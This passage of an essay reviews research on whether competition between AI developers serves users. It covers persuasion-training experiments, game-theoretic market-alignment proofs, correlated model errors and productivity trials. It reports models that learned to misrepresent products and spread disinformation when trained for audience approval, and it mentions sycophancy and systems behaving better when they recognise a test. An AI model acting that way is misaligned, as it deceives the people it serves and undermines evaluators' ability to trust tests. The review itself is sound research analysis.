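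Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 invented characters. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down some thoughts and chose the message it preferred. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to reproduce the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before them. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. A stronger model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the source material and flagged harmful ones.

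| Share of messages flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
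| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm type, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the changes were small inventions. For example, a pitch for a watch case gained a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description did not mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

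The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining some results from different models or training methods. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won about 56% of the time.

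Two results don't fit the pessimistic argument well. Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so a model can win an audience and become more accurate. Rejection fine-tuning raised the rate of misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, but those pitches won only 50.1% of contests against the untrained model's. The audience hardly preferred the less honest model, so something other than success with customers may have caused the change. The main results compare the trained models only with the untrained ones. A third group, trained on messages picked at random, would help show how much of the harm came from the audience's choices.

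The rates for sales are also low enough for errors by the grader to matter. On 1,024 test products, a rise from 0.91% to 1.43% means about 15 pitches instead of about 9. El and Zou checked the grader against human judgment and found no false alarms among ten honest pitches, but ten is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income, the models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0%, populism rose by 19.3% and disinformation about candidates did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

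El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions by the untrained Llama and by the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), which is close to its result with the simulated audience and very unlikely to be chance. Simulated customers can therefore predict which descriptions real readers will like. This doesn't show that people liked the false claims, since the grader had flagged only 2.60% of the trained model's pitches.

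The simulated audience saw only the messages, so nobody could receive a watch case, find that it wasn't silicone and return it. The experiment therefore sets q in the formula close to zero for everything the product does after the sale. That makes it a good test of what happens when customers can't check claims, but a poor guide to what happens when they can. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. Also, the user of the AI system here is the seller, who may be very satisfied with it even when it misleads shoppers.

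Simulated customers may become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them. El and Zou point out that a sales model would then try to persuade another model, much as in the experiment. But an agent could check each claim against the manufacturer's specifications, which few human shoppers do.

### If customers have less money to spend

Customers influence firms only as long as firms need their money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this influence without any sudden takeover. According to the paper, economies currently serve people fairly well partly because people choose what to buy and partly because firms can't operate without human workers. These two forms of control are connected because most people get their spending money from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to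 pay for labour.

If AI replaces most human labour, wages shrink and households have less to spend unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Competition would push firms toward replacing workers, because a company that insists on close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that where an economy already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human managers do. This last point is close to Christiano's argument. The point about spending is separate and would hold even if users could judge every product perfectly.

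This argument is a forecast about an economy that doesn't yet exist, and it depends on AI doing nearly all kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich in absolute terms, by owning stock or receiving a basic income, even as their share of total spending shrank. They might still be able to buy excellent assistants, just as left-handed people can buy left-handed scissors despite being a small part of the market. The comparison fails if AI businesses outbid people for things that both need, such as land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this is one way people could become poor in a growing economy.

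## The case that competition works only under certain conditions

Users can do well even if no developer shares their aims, provided the developers' aims differ from theirs in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically and proves when it holds. On this view, the optimists may be right that competition can work against faults that only some developers have, while the pessimists may be right that it does nothing about faults that every developer's training produces.

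### How the game works

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies built or sponsored about treatments. Each company wants patients to recover, but it also wants doctors to prescribe its drugs. The doctor cares only about the patients. In the model, each party has a utility function that assigns a score from 0 to 1 to every combination of the doctor's action and the true state of affairs, such as what is wrong with the patient.

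The game has five steps:

1. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI will reply to anything the doctor might say. Releasing a trained model is a commitment of this kind.
2. The doctor learns how each AI behaves, and decides how to question them and how to act on their answers.
3. A patient arrives. The doctor observes some facts, and the AIs have other information that bears on the case.
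4. The doctor talks to each AI separately.
5. She prescribes a drug, and she and the companies receive their scores.

The companies choose their rules knowing that the doctor will respond to them. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if no company could raise its score by changing only its own rule. Collina and colleagues ask how badly the doctor could do in any equilibrium, compared with what she would get from a single AI that shared her aims exactly.

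### Biases that cancel out

The answer depends on a condition they call market alignment. It must be possible to blend the companies' utility functions so that the result comes close to the doctor's:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε for every action and every state.

Here u is the doctor's utility function, U₁ to Uₖ are the companies' utility functions, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. The weights w₁ to wₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. They have to exist, but nobody has to know them.

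Suppose drug 1 is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug 2 is worth 0.5. Company 1 makes drug 1 and company 2 makes drug 2, so each scores its own drug 0.2 too high and its rival's 0.2 too low.

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the patient | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Company 1's score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Company 2's score | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Neither company shares the doctor's aims, but their average matches them exactly, so ε is 0.

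To see how this helps her, suppose both AIs recommend drug 2. The patient gets 0.5 and company 1 gets only 0.3. If company 1 replaces its AI with a truthful one, the doctor will find that it gives better results and rely on it. She will then prescribe drug 1, and company 1's score will rise to 0.8. So it was not an equilibrium for both AIs to recommend drug 2. Company 2 now gets 0.4 instead of 0.7, but it can't prevent this, because the doctor will ignore its AI if it keeps recommending the worse drug.

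The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose the doctor does more than 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Any company could offer her that AI, and she would take it. In an equilibrium, no company gains by offering it, so the switch would not raise any company's score or any weighted average of their scores. But one such average is within ε of the doctor's own score, so a switch that raised her score by more than 2ε would raise that average too. This is a contradiction, so her shortfall is at most 2ε.

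### Three versions of the guarantee

In the simplest version, the doctor consults every AI before each decision. The guarantee then holds if a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action given everything she and the AIs know. This is a strong requirement, since a short conversation may not convey a complicated diagnosis.

In a second version, a perfectly aligned AI only has to give the doctor a good estimate of how each treatment would turn out. But she must report her beliefs honestly throughout the conversation and choose by "quantal response", which means she usually picks the treatment that looks best but sometimes picks another. Choosing this way helps because a small difference in what she learns then makes only a small difference to what she does, so it hardly matters which company informed her. She loses a little from the occasional poor choice. The proof also requires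 that her information and the AIs' overlap in a particular way.

The version closest to ordinary buying needs neither of these assumptions. The doctor tries every AI, works out how well she would do on average with each one, and uses only the best. If market alignment holds, she again does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Collina and colleagues suggest that she or her employer might sign a contract with one supplier after a period of evaluation.

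All this depends on the companies reacting to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor wants convictions and the defence wants acquittals, and their scores add up to the judge's. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor says "guilty" every time. The defence says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, the most it can include and still be believed. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2. So even when developers' biases balance perfectly, a market can serve its users badly if the developers ignore their rivals.

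### A flaw that every developer shares

Now suppose both companies make drug 2 under licence, and both overrate it by 0.2. Each scores drug 1 at 0.6 and drug 2 at 0.7. Any weighted average of their scores is also 0.6 and 0.7, so drug 2 still ranks first. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, because it moves both scores equally.

The smallest possible error in this case is 0.1 (subtract 0.1 from both scores to get 0.5 and 0.6, against true values of 0.6 and 0.5). The theorem then promises the doctor only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. She actually gets 0.5 by prescribing drug 2 every time, so the theorem is correct but no use to her. Both AIs recommend the wrong drug, and neither company has a reason to change, since a truthful AI would reduce its score from 0.7 to 0.6. (If both AIs happened to be truthful, that would be an equilibrium too, because neither company could mislead her alone. But nothing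 in the game pushes them towards it.)

More generally, each developer's aims combine the user's aims, a bias of its own and a bias that all developers share. Blending these aims can cancel the individual biases but never the shared one. Sycophancy is an obvious candidate for a shared bias, since developers train on the choices of similar raters. Another is the incentive to keep people chatting longer, if every developer's income depends on it. A fee that a developer earns simply for being chosen would instead strengthen the guarantee, because it would give each developer another reason to offer the AI that serves the user best.

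One company with a weaker bias can be enough to restore competition. If a third company overrates drug 2 by only 0.05, it scores drug 1 at 0.6 and drug 2 at 0.55, so it prefers the right one. It then gains by offering a truthful AI, which the doctor will choose. Competition therefore fails to remove a shared flaw only if every developer has it strongly enough to change which option it prefers.

### Many users and one model

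The doctor is the only user in the game, but real developers serve millions of people who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the game to many users and find that the outcome depends on whether a developer can treat them differently. In the personalised game, each developer commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with a memory of past conversations might. In the anonymous game, each developer commits to one rule for all users, as with an AI model that anyone can download.

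The extension has a weaker and a stronger condition. Under Weak Market Alignment, each provider's aims split into one part per user, and a blend of the providers' parts for any one user roughly matches that user's aims. Under Strong Market Alignment, each provider's aims are roughly a blend of the users' aims. Such a provider wishes its users well, though it may care about some much more than others.

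In the personalised game, the weak condition ensures that each user does about as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers in question know. It does not ensure this in the anonymous game, as an example with two investors shows. One of ten shares is about to rise. Each investor scores 0.9 for buying it and 0.1 for staying out, and a blind guess is worth only 0.09. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if investor 1 buys the right share, and 2/3 if investor 2 stays out. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the investors swapped. If both providers reveal nothing, both investors stay out and each provider gets 2/3. If either provider names the share publicly, both investors buy it and each provider gets 1/3. Revealing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, in which each investor gets 0.1 instead of the 0.9 they could have had.

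When providers can personalise their advice, they no longer both stay silent. Provider 1 can tell investor 1 alone and collect the full 1, and provider 2 can do the same with investor 2. Once both have done so, each provider gets only 1/3, but neither can do better by returning to silence. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older economic result in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer end up competing away their profits.

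An anonymous model can also serve everyone well under the stronger condition, for instance if the providers can reveal everything they know. But a new user can remove this protection. In one example, a user gets the maximum score of 1 until a second user arrives whom the only provider would prefer to keep uninformed. The provider then stops informing anyone, and the first user's score falls to 2/3. In the personalised game, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives. If some group of providers meets the condition, others with worse aims can also enter the market without weakening the guarantee.

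The model probably makes personalisation look better than it is. An AI that knows a user well can also flatter that user more effectively, but this does no harm in the model because users choose between providers by how well their decisions turn out.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a blend of several AIs comes closer to a person's views than any single AI does. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an everyday person with common sense, and these ratings stood in for the user's aims. The same model then rated the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of its instructions, which stood in for 100 differently flawed AIs. The best blend had about 52% less error (average squared difference) than the best single AI. In a similar experiment that used human viewers' average film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%,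 depending on how the researchers restricted the weight on each AI in the blend.

These 100 AIs were one model with 100 sets of instructions, so they all shared any flaw in the model. In the moral test, the target shared it too, so the test could not have revealed it. The film test is better in this respect because its target came from people. In that test, a simple average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI, so users who weighted every AI equally could not count on the errors cancelling out.

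A third test compared nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys with real people's answers. Blends of models again came closer to individuals' answers than any single model did, and generally improved as more models were added. The extension repeated this with groups of people instead of individuals. The fit varied by group, and among political groups the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. The error was about 30% to 40% larger under the strong condition than under the weak one. The theorems require the error to be small for every action and state, but these tests measured only the average error. The tests also treat a model's answers as its developer's aims, but a company can train a model with mainstream opinions and still want users to stay online longer than is good for them.

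Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user keeps the best AI, with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider improved the result significantly. This suggests that competition can help even in a market with only a few developers, if they are biased in different ways.

### Whether models from different developers err alike

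One route to market alignment needs no rival drug companies. If every developer tries to build what users want and misses at random, the errors average out when there are enough developers. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many would guarantee this. For two drugs, two kinds of patient, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, it gives 254 developers. Fewer would often be enough, because the formula covers the worst case and weights all developers equally. But it also assumes that their errors are independent.

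The evidence on test questions is against independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice would have produced 33%. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as one would expect. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, progress will leave fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them will be common to every product on sale. (Part of the pattern may have a duller explanation. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the good models will appear to make the same mistake.)

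Changing supplier only somewhat reduces the chance of meeting the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 across families. If models' errors are equal in size and have a correlation of 0.26, even averaging many models leaves about half of a single model's typical error (the square root of 0.26 is 0.51).

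Mistakes that every model makes are much rarer than mistakes that two models share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reported that all 37 models in its sample failed the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model tried failed the same 5% or so of the problems in a mathematics test. In a test of graduate-level science, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. For most questions, then, at least one developer sells a model that gets the answer right, but the customer still has to find out which one.

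Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job and correctly ranked low, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

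None of these studies measured shared aims. Developers lose customers over wrong chemistry answers, so they all try to fix them. The doctor's problem, by contrast, arose because both companies profited from the same error. Correlated mistakes show that similar training can produce similar faults. That makes a common habit such as flattery more plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the habit is in each product.

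### Whether customers compare and switch

The model works only if customers try several AIs. The best data on what customers do come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed three releases there in early 2025. Customers adopted each new model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rival companies' models did not visibly change. Two releases from Google seemed to attract new demand without taking much from existing models. Popular apps for coding and for chatting with invented characters each used several models.

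*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, weakens the last finding. It added data from companies that buy models through Microsoft. The proportion of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation with the others. This is much closer to the version of the game in which the user tries every AI and keeps the best than to the version in which she consults them all each time.

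Customers on OpenRouter also switch models, so a developer whose model disappoints them can lose them quickly. A leading model usually stayed in first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. In the journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent turnover among the leaders.

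Neither study covers people who use consumer apps such as ChatGPT. A software company on OpenRouter can change models easily and can compare them by running the same thousand tasks through each. Someone whose assistant remembers two years of conversations has more to lose by switching and no similar way to compare assistants. The café owner and the email writer are in this second group. The evidence of lively competition therefore comes mostly from customers who needed the least protection.

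It is also unclear what customers are selecting for. Fradkin noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it cost more than twice as much per input token and scored 60% on a coding test against Gemini's 73%. He suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test did not measure, but also mentions branding, convenient links with coding tools and better "vibes". The first explanation would mean that customers were rewarding benefit, but under the others they may have been responding to appeal.

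### What a trial period can reveal

In the game, the doctor works out exactly how well she would do with each AI, but in a real trial she has to estimate this from a sample of patients. Suppose drug 1 cures 60% of patients and drug 2 cures 50%, and one AI always recommends drug 1 while the other always recommends drug 2. A doctor who tries each AI on 20 patients and keeps the one with more cures, tossing a coin if they tie, will keep the wrong one about a quarter of the time. To reduce this risk to 5%, she needs about 135 patients for each AI. A hospital can manage that, but a single doctor may not see that many similar cases in a year, and by the end of the year both companies may have replaced their models.

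Replacement matters because the proof assumes companies keep to the conversation rules they have chosen. Collina and colleagues argue that this assumption suits models with fixed parameters, which are expensive to retrain, but accept that it may suit future AI agents less well as these change over time. The assumption also fails if, as Christiano warned, systems behave better when they recognise a test.

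Larger samples don't help with effects that users can't see. Patients can see whether they recover, but clients often can't tell whether they benefited from a credence good such as legal advice. When people try a chatbot in practice, their evidence is often closer to that in the Moloch's Bargain experiment, where the audience saw only the messages, than to a count of cured patients.

If users compare AIs by perceived value, which includes appeal, the same proof holds, but it guarantees perceived value instead. When the developers' aims balance out around what pleases users, competition will give users roughly what they would get from an AI built to please them. Developers who depend on subscriptions from satisfied customers may well come closer to meeting this condition than the original one. How far the guarantee protects users' real interests therefore depends on how accurately they can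 judge what an AI has done for them.

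## Whether users can tell that an AI system has helped them

To know whether an AI system has helped, a user must compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they can't observe. A programmer who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with an assistant doesn't find out how long the same bug would have taken without one. So even when the finished work is easy to check, the assistant's contribution can be a credence good, meaning one whose value is hard to judge even after use. Researchers can estimate AI's effect by choosing at random who may use it, or on which tasks, and then ask users how much they think it helped.

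### The 2025 trial of experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

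The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but it had made them 19% longer. Outside experts, who forecast the result from a description of the trial, were even less accurate. The table applies these percentages to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
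| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The estimated slowdown was 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would mean the programmers were wrong, because they thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

The programmers had recorded the times themselves, but each did only about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and some tasks took minutes while others took hours. Nobody could have seen a 19% difference in so few tasks. This explains why a programmer might not know whether AI had helped, but not why the guesses leaned so far in its favour. The programmers seem to have kept the opinion they started with. Their average estimate moved by only four percentage points after about 30 hours of work each, so they learned very little about this experience good from using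 it.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to the setting. They warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models speeding up the same people. The trial is now badly out of date as a guide to how useful AI is to programmers, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool repeatedly, on work they know well, and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

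### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

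Neither result rules out an effect of zero, but METR believes that both probably understate the benefit. A growing number of programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. METR thinks the cut in pay, from $150 in the first trial, also put people off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

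For example, suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the study, the remaining six show no saving.

The programmers who refused to work without AI were acting on their own judgment of the tools, and they may have been right that the tools helped them. By early 2026, METR thought it likely that they were getting more of a speed-up than a year before. This weakens the argument of pessimists who cite the first trial as proof that users overrate AI.

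Evidence from one company that told its programmers to double their output with AI gives some support for this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that programmers got about 12% more code changes accepted when they started using AI, rising to 1.5 times the original number as their use accumulated. The company undid changes no more often than before. However, programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the keenest may have been improving anyway. Each reviewer was also handling about twice as many changes and increasingly approved them without comment. If reviewers look less closely, some faults may take longer to find.

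A user's refusal to give up a tool doesn't prove that the tool helps, because the user may have come to depend on it. Someone who can no longer face writing an awkward email without an assistant would also turn down $50 an hour to write one unaided. One programmer told METR that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. AI may have made that programmer faster, but the programmer may also have got out of the habit of working without it.

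### What people think they gain, and what they would pay

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

A gain in speed can differ from a gain in value because people take on different work when some of it starts to take less time. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken much longer, but the project had little need for it. The researcher can be right about the hours saved on the dashboard and still overestimate how much AI has helped.

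Respondents also looked back to March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown, and estimated that their work then was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. The two groups did different work and answered different questions, so both results could be true, but METR gives other reasons to doubt the self-reports. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this was because they knew about the first trial and had corrected for it. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value they were adding.

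Survey respondents also said what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. This is close to a direct measure of perceived value, and it is high. METR treats it as weak evidence of benefit, partly because the question was hypothetical and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. Even an accurate figure would combine the help people got with their enjoyment of using the tools.

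Trials that compare AI with no AI are hard to run when people refuse to work without it, so METR has tried giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the results that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that the newer model was better for this task, but it can't show how much either model helped because no group worked without AI.

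A defender of competition could say that customers mostly need to know which AI product helps them more. Suppose a user believes that one assistant saves three hours a week and another saves five, when they actually save one and three. The user overestimates both but still buys the better one. Market selection between AI products can work well as long as users overrate them all by about the same amount.

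But suppose the true figures are losses of three hours and one hour. The customer again picks the better assistant, but would have done better with none. Competition would then improve the products until they became useful, and users would pay for them in the meantime. Something like this may have happened to METR's programmers, whose tools seem to have gone from slowing them down to speeding them up within about a year. This is much less comforting where the products are not getting better in the respect that users can't see.

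### Students who practised better and learned less

An AI assistant can improve the work a student hands in while reducing how much the student learns from it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

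During practice, one group of classes used only notes and textbooks. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given the correct solutions and instructions, written with teachers, to give hints instead of answers. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes what the pupils thought they had gained.

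| | Practice score, compared with the textbook group | Exam score, compared with the textbook group | What pupils believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done significantly better |

For instance, if the textbook group had scored 40 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam.

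The chat records suggest why. Most pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it down, although it was right only 51% of the time. Those with GPT Tutor more often tried the problem themselves or asked for help with it. A current model would probably get nearly all of these problems right, which would improve practice scores further but might do little for exam scores, since pupils don't learn much from copying correct answers either.

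METR's programmers had too little information to see the effect of AI, while the pupils were misled by how well their practice was going. Bastani and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that pupils who used GPT Base as a crutch did not notice they were learning less. The exam came straight afterwards and counted towards their grades, but a pupil who does badly in an exam can't tell how they would have done after practising from the textbook. A teacher could have found out in an afternoon by having one class practise with GPT Base and another from the textbook, then comparing their exam results.

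The pupils' beliefs would not have led them entirely astray as customers. Pupils choosing between the two assistants by how much they thought they had learned would have picked GPT Tutor, which did no measurable harm. They would have gone wrong in choosing between GPT Base and the textbook, which seemed equally good to them. (What they would in fact have chosen is another matter, since some of them presumably wanted to finish the exercises quickly.)

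The experiment covered one subject in one school over a few hours, when chatbots were a novelty. A comparison of university classes had different results. UMass Amherst reports that Christian Rojas and two co-authors found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades when students could use AI, but students with AI were more satisfied and spent less time on homework and revision. If they learned the same amount in less time, their satisfaction was justified. They also developed a habit of editing the AI's output and catching its mistakes, which few of the pupils with GPT Base seem to have done.

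### What firms can measure

A company that buys AI for hundreds of programmers has records that no single user has, so it should be better able to judge whether the AI helps. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied such records from 718 firms. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events, such as code submissions and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms after they adopted it with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet done so. This comparison measures the effect of adopting AI if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

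After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of code for review. Earlier tools, which suggest code as the programmer works, had raised these figures by only 12% and 5%, and neither increase was statistically significant. Chen and Stratton also counted the individual jobs that reached the live product and the whole projects that firms finished. These rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from no change. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

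Much of the difference disappeared in code review, where a colleague checks new code before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes. A programmer at one of these firms who feels much faster may be right about their own work but not see the extra time their colleagues spend reviewing it.

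Other studies also find that AI increases coding activity more than productivity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached the app stores, without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews. At Anthropic, contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimated from this that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold.

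Chen and Stratton needed hundreds of firms for this answer, because a firm that has given AI to everyone has no one to compare them with. Even experts with unusual access struggle to measure how much AI helps. In autumn 2026 a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Other buyers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic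 removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Most companies use simpler methods, such as asking their staff. Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, surveys developers every year, and their answers have been unstable. In 2024 only 38% reported that AI saved them any time, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, and a year later 99% did. In Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% reported saving more than ten hours a week. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) reports that the share saving at least ten hours fell to 25% in 2026, although 87% still agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) puts the 2026 share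 at 26%.

The tools almost certainly did not get worse over that year. Developers may have started to notice drawbacks they used to overlook. In the 2026 survey, 65% reported extra work reviewing code that AI had written, which agrees with what Chen and Stratton found in company records. If that explains the fall, the survey supports the case for competition, because users corrected an inflated opinion within about a year. Developers may instead have forgotten what the work was like before AI, and begun comparing this year's AI with last year's. Atlassian also surveyed different groups, 3,500 developers and managers in 2025 and about 1,100 specialists and 400 managers in 2026, so the fall doesn't show that any particular person changed their mind.

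Only 42% of managers in the 2026 survey believed they were measuring the right things to show what they had gained from AI, and 60% of staff reported that their company treated the use of AI as a sign of productivity. A firm that does this will record a benefit whenever people use the product, whether or not it helps them.

### Whether independent tests close the gap

Independent testers, like Akerlof's trusted merchants, could judge products for buyers who can't. One of the most useful things they can measure about an AI model is how often it guesses. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell a confident guess from knowledge.

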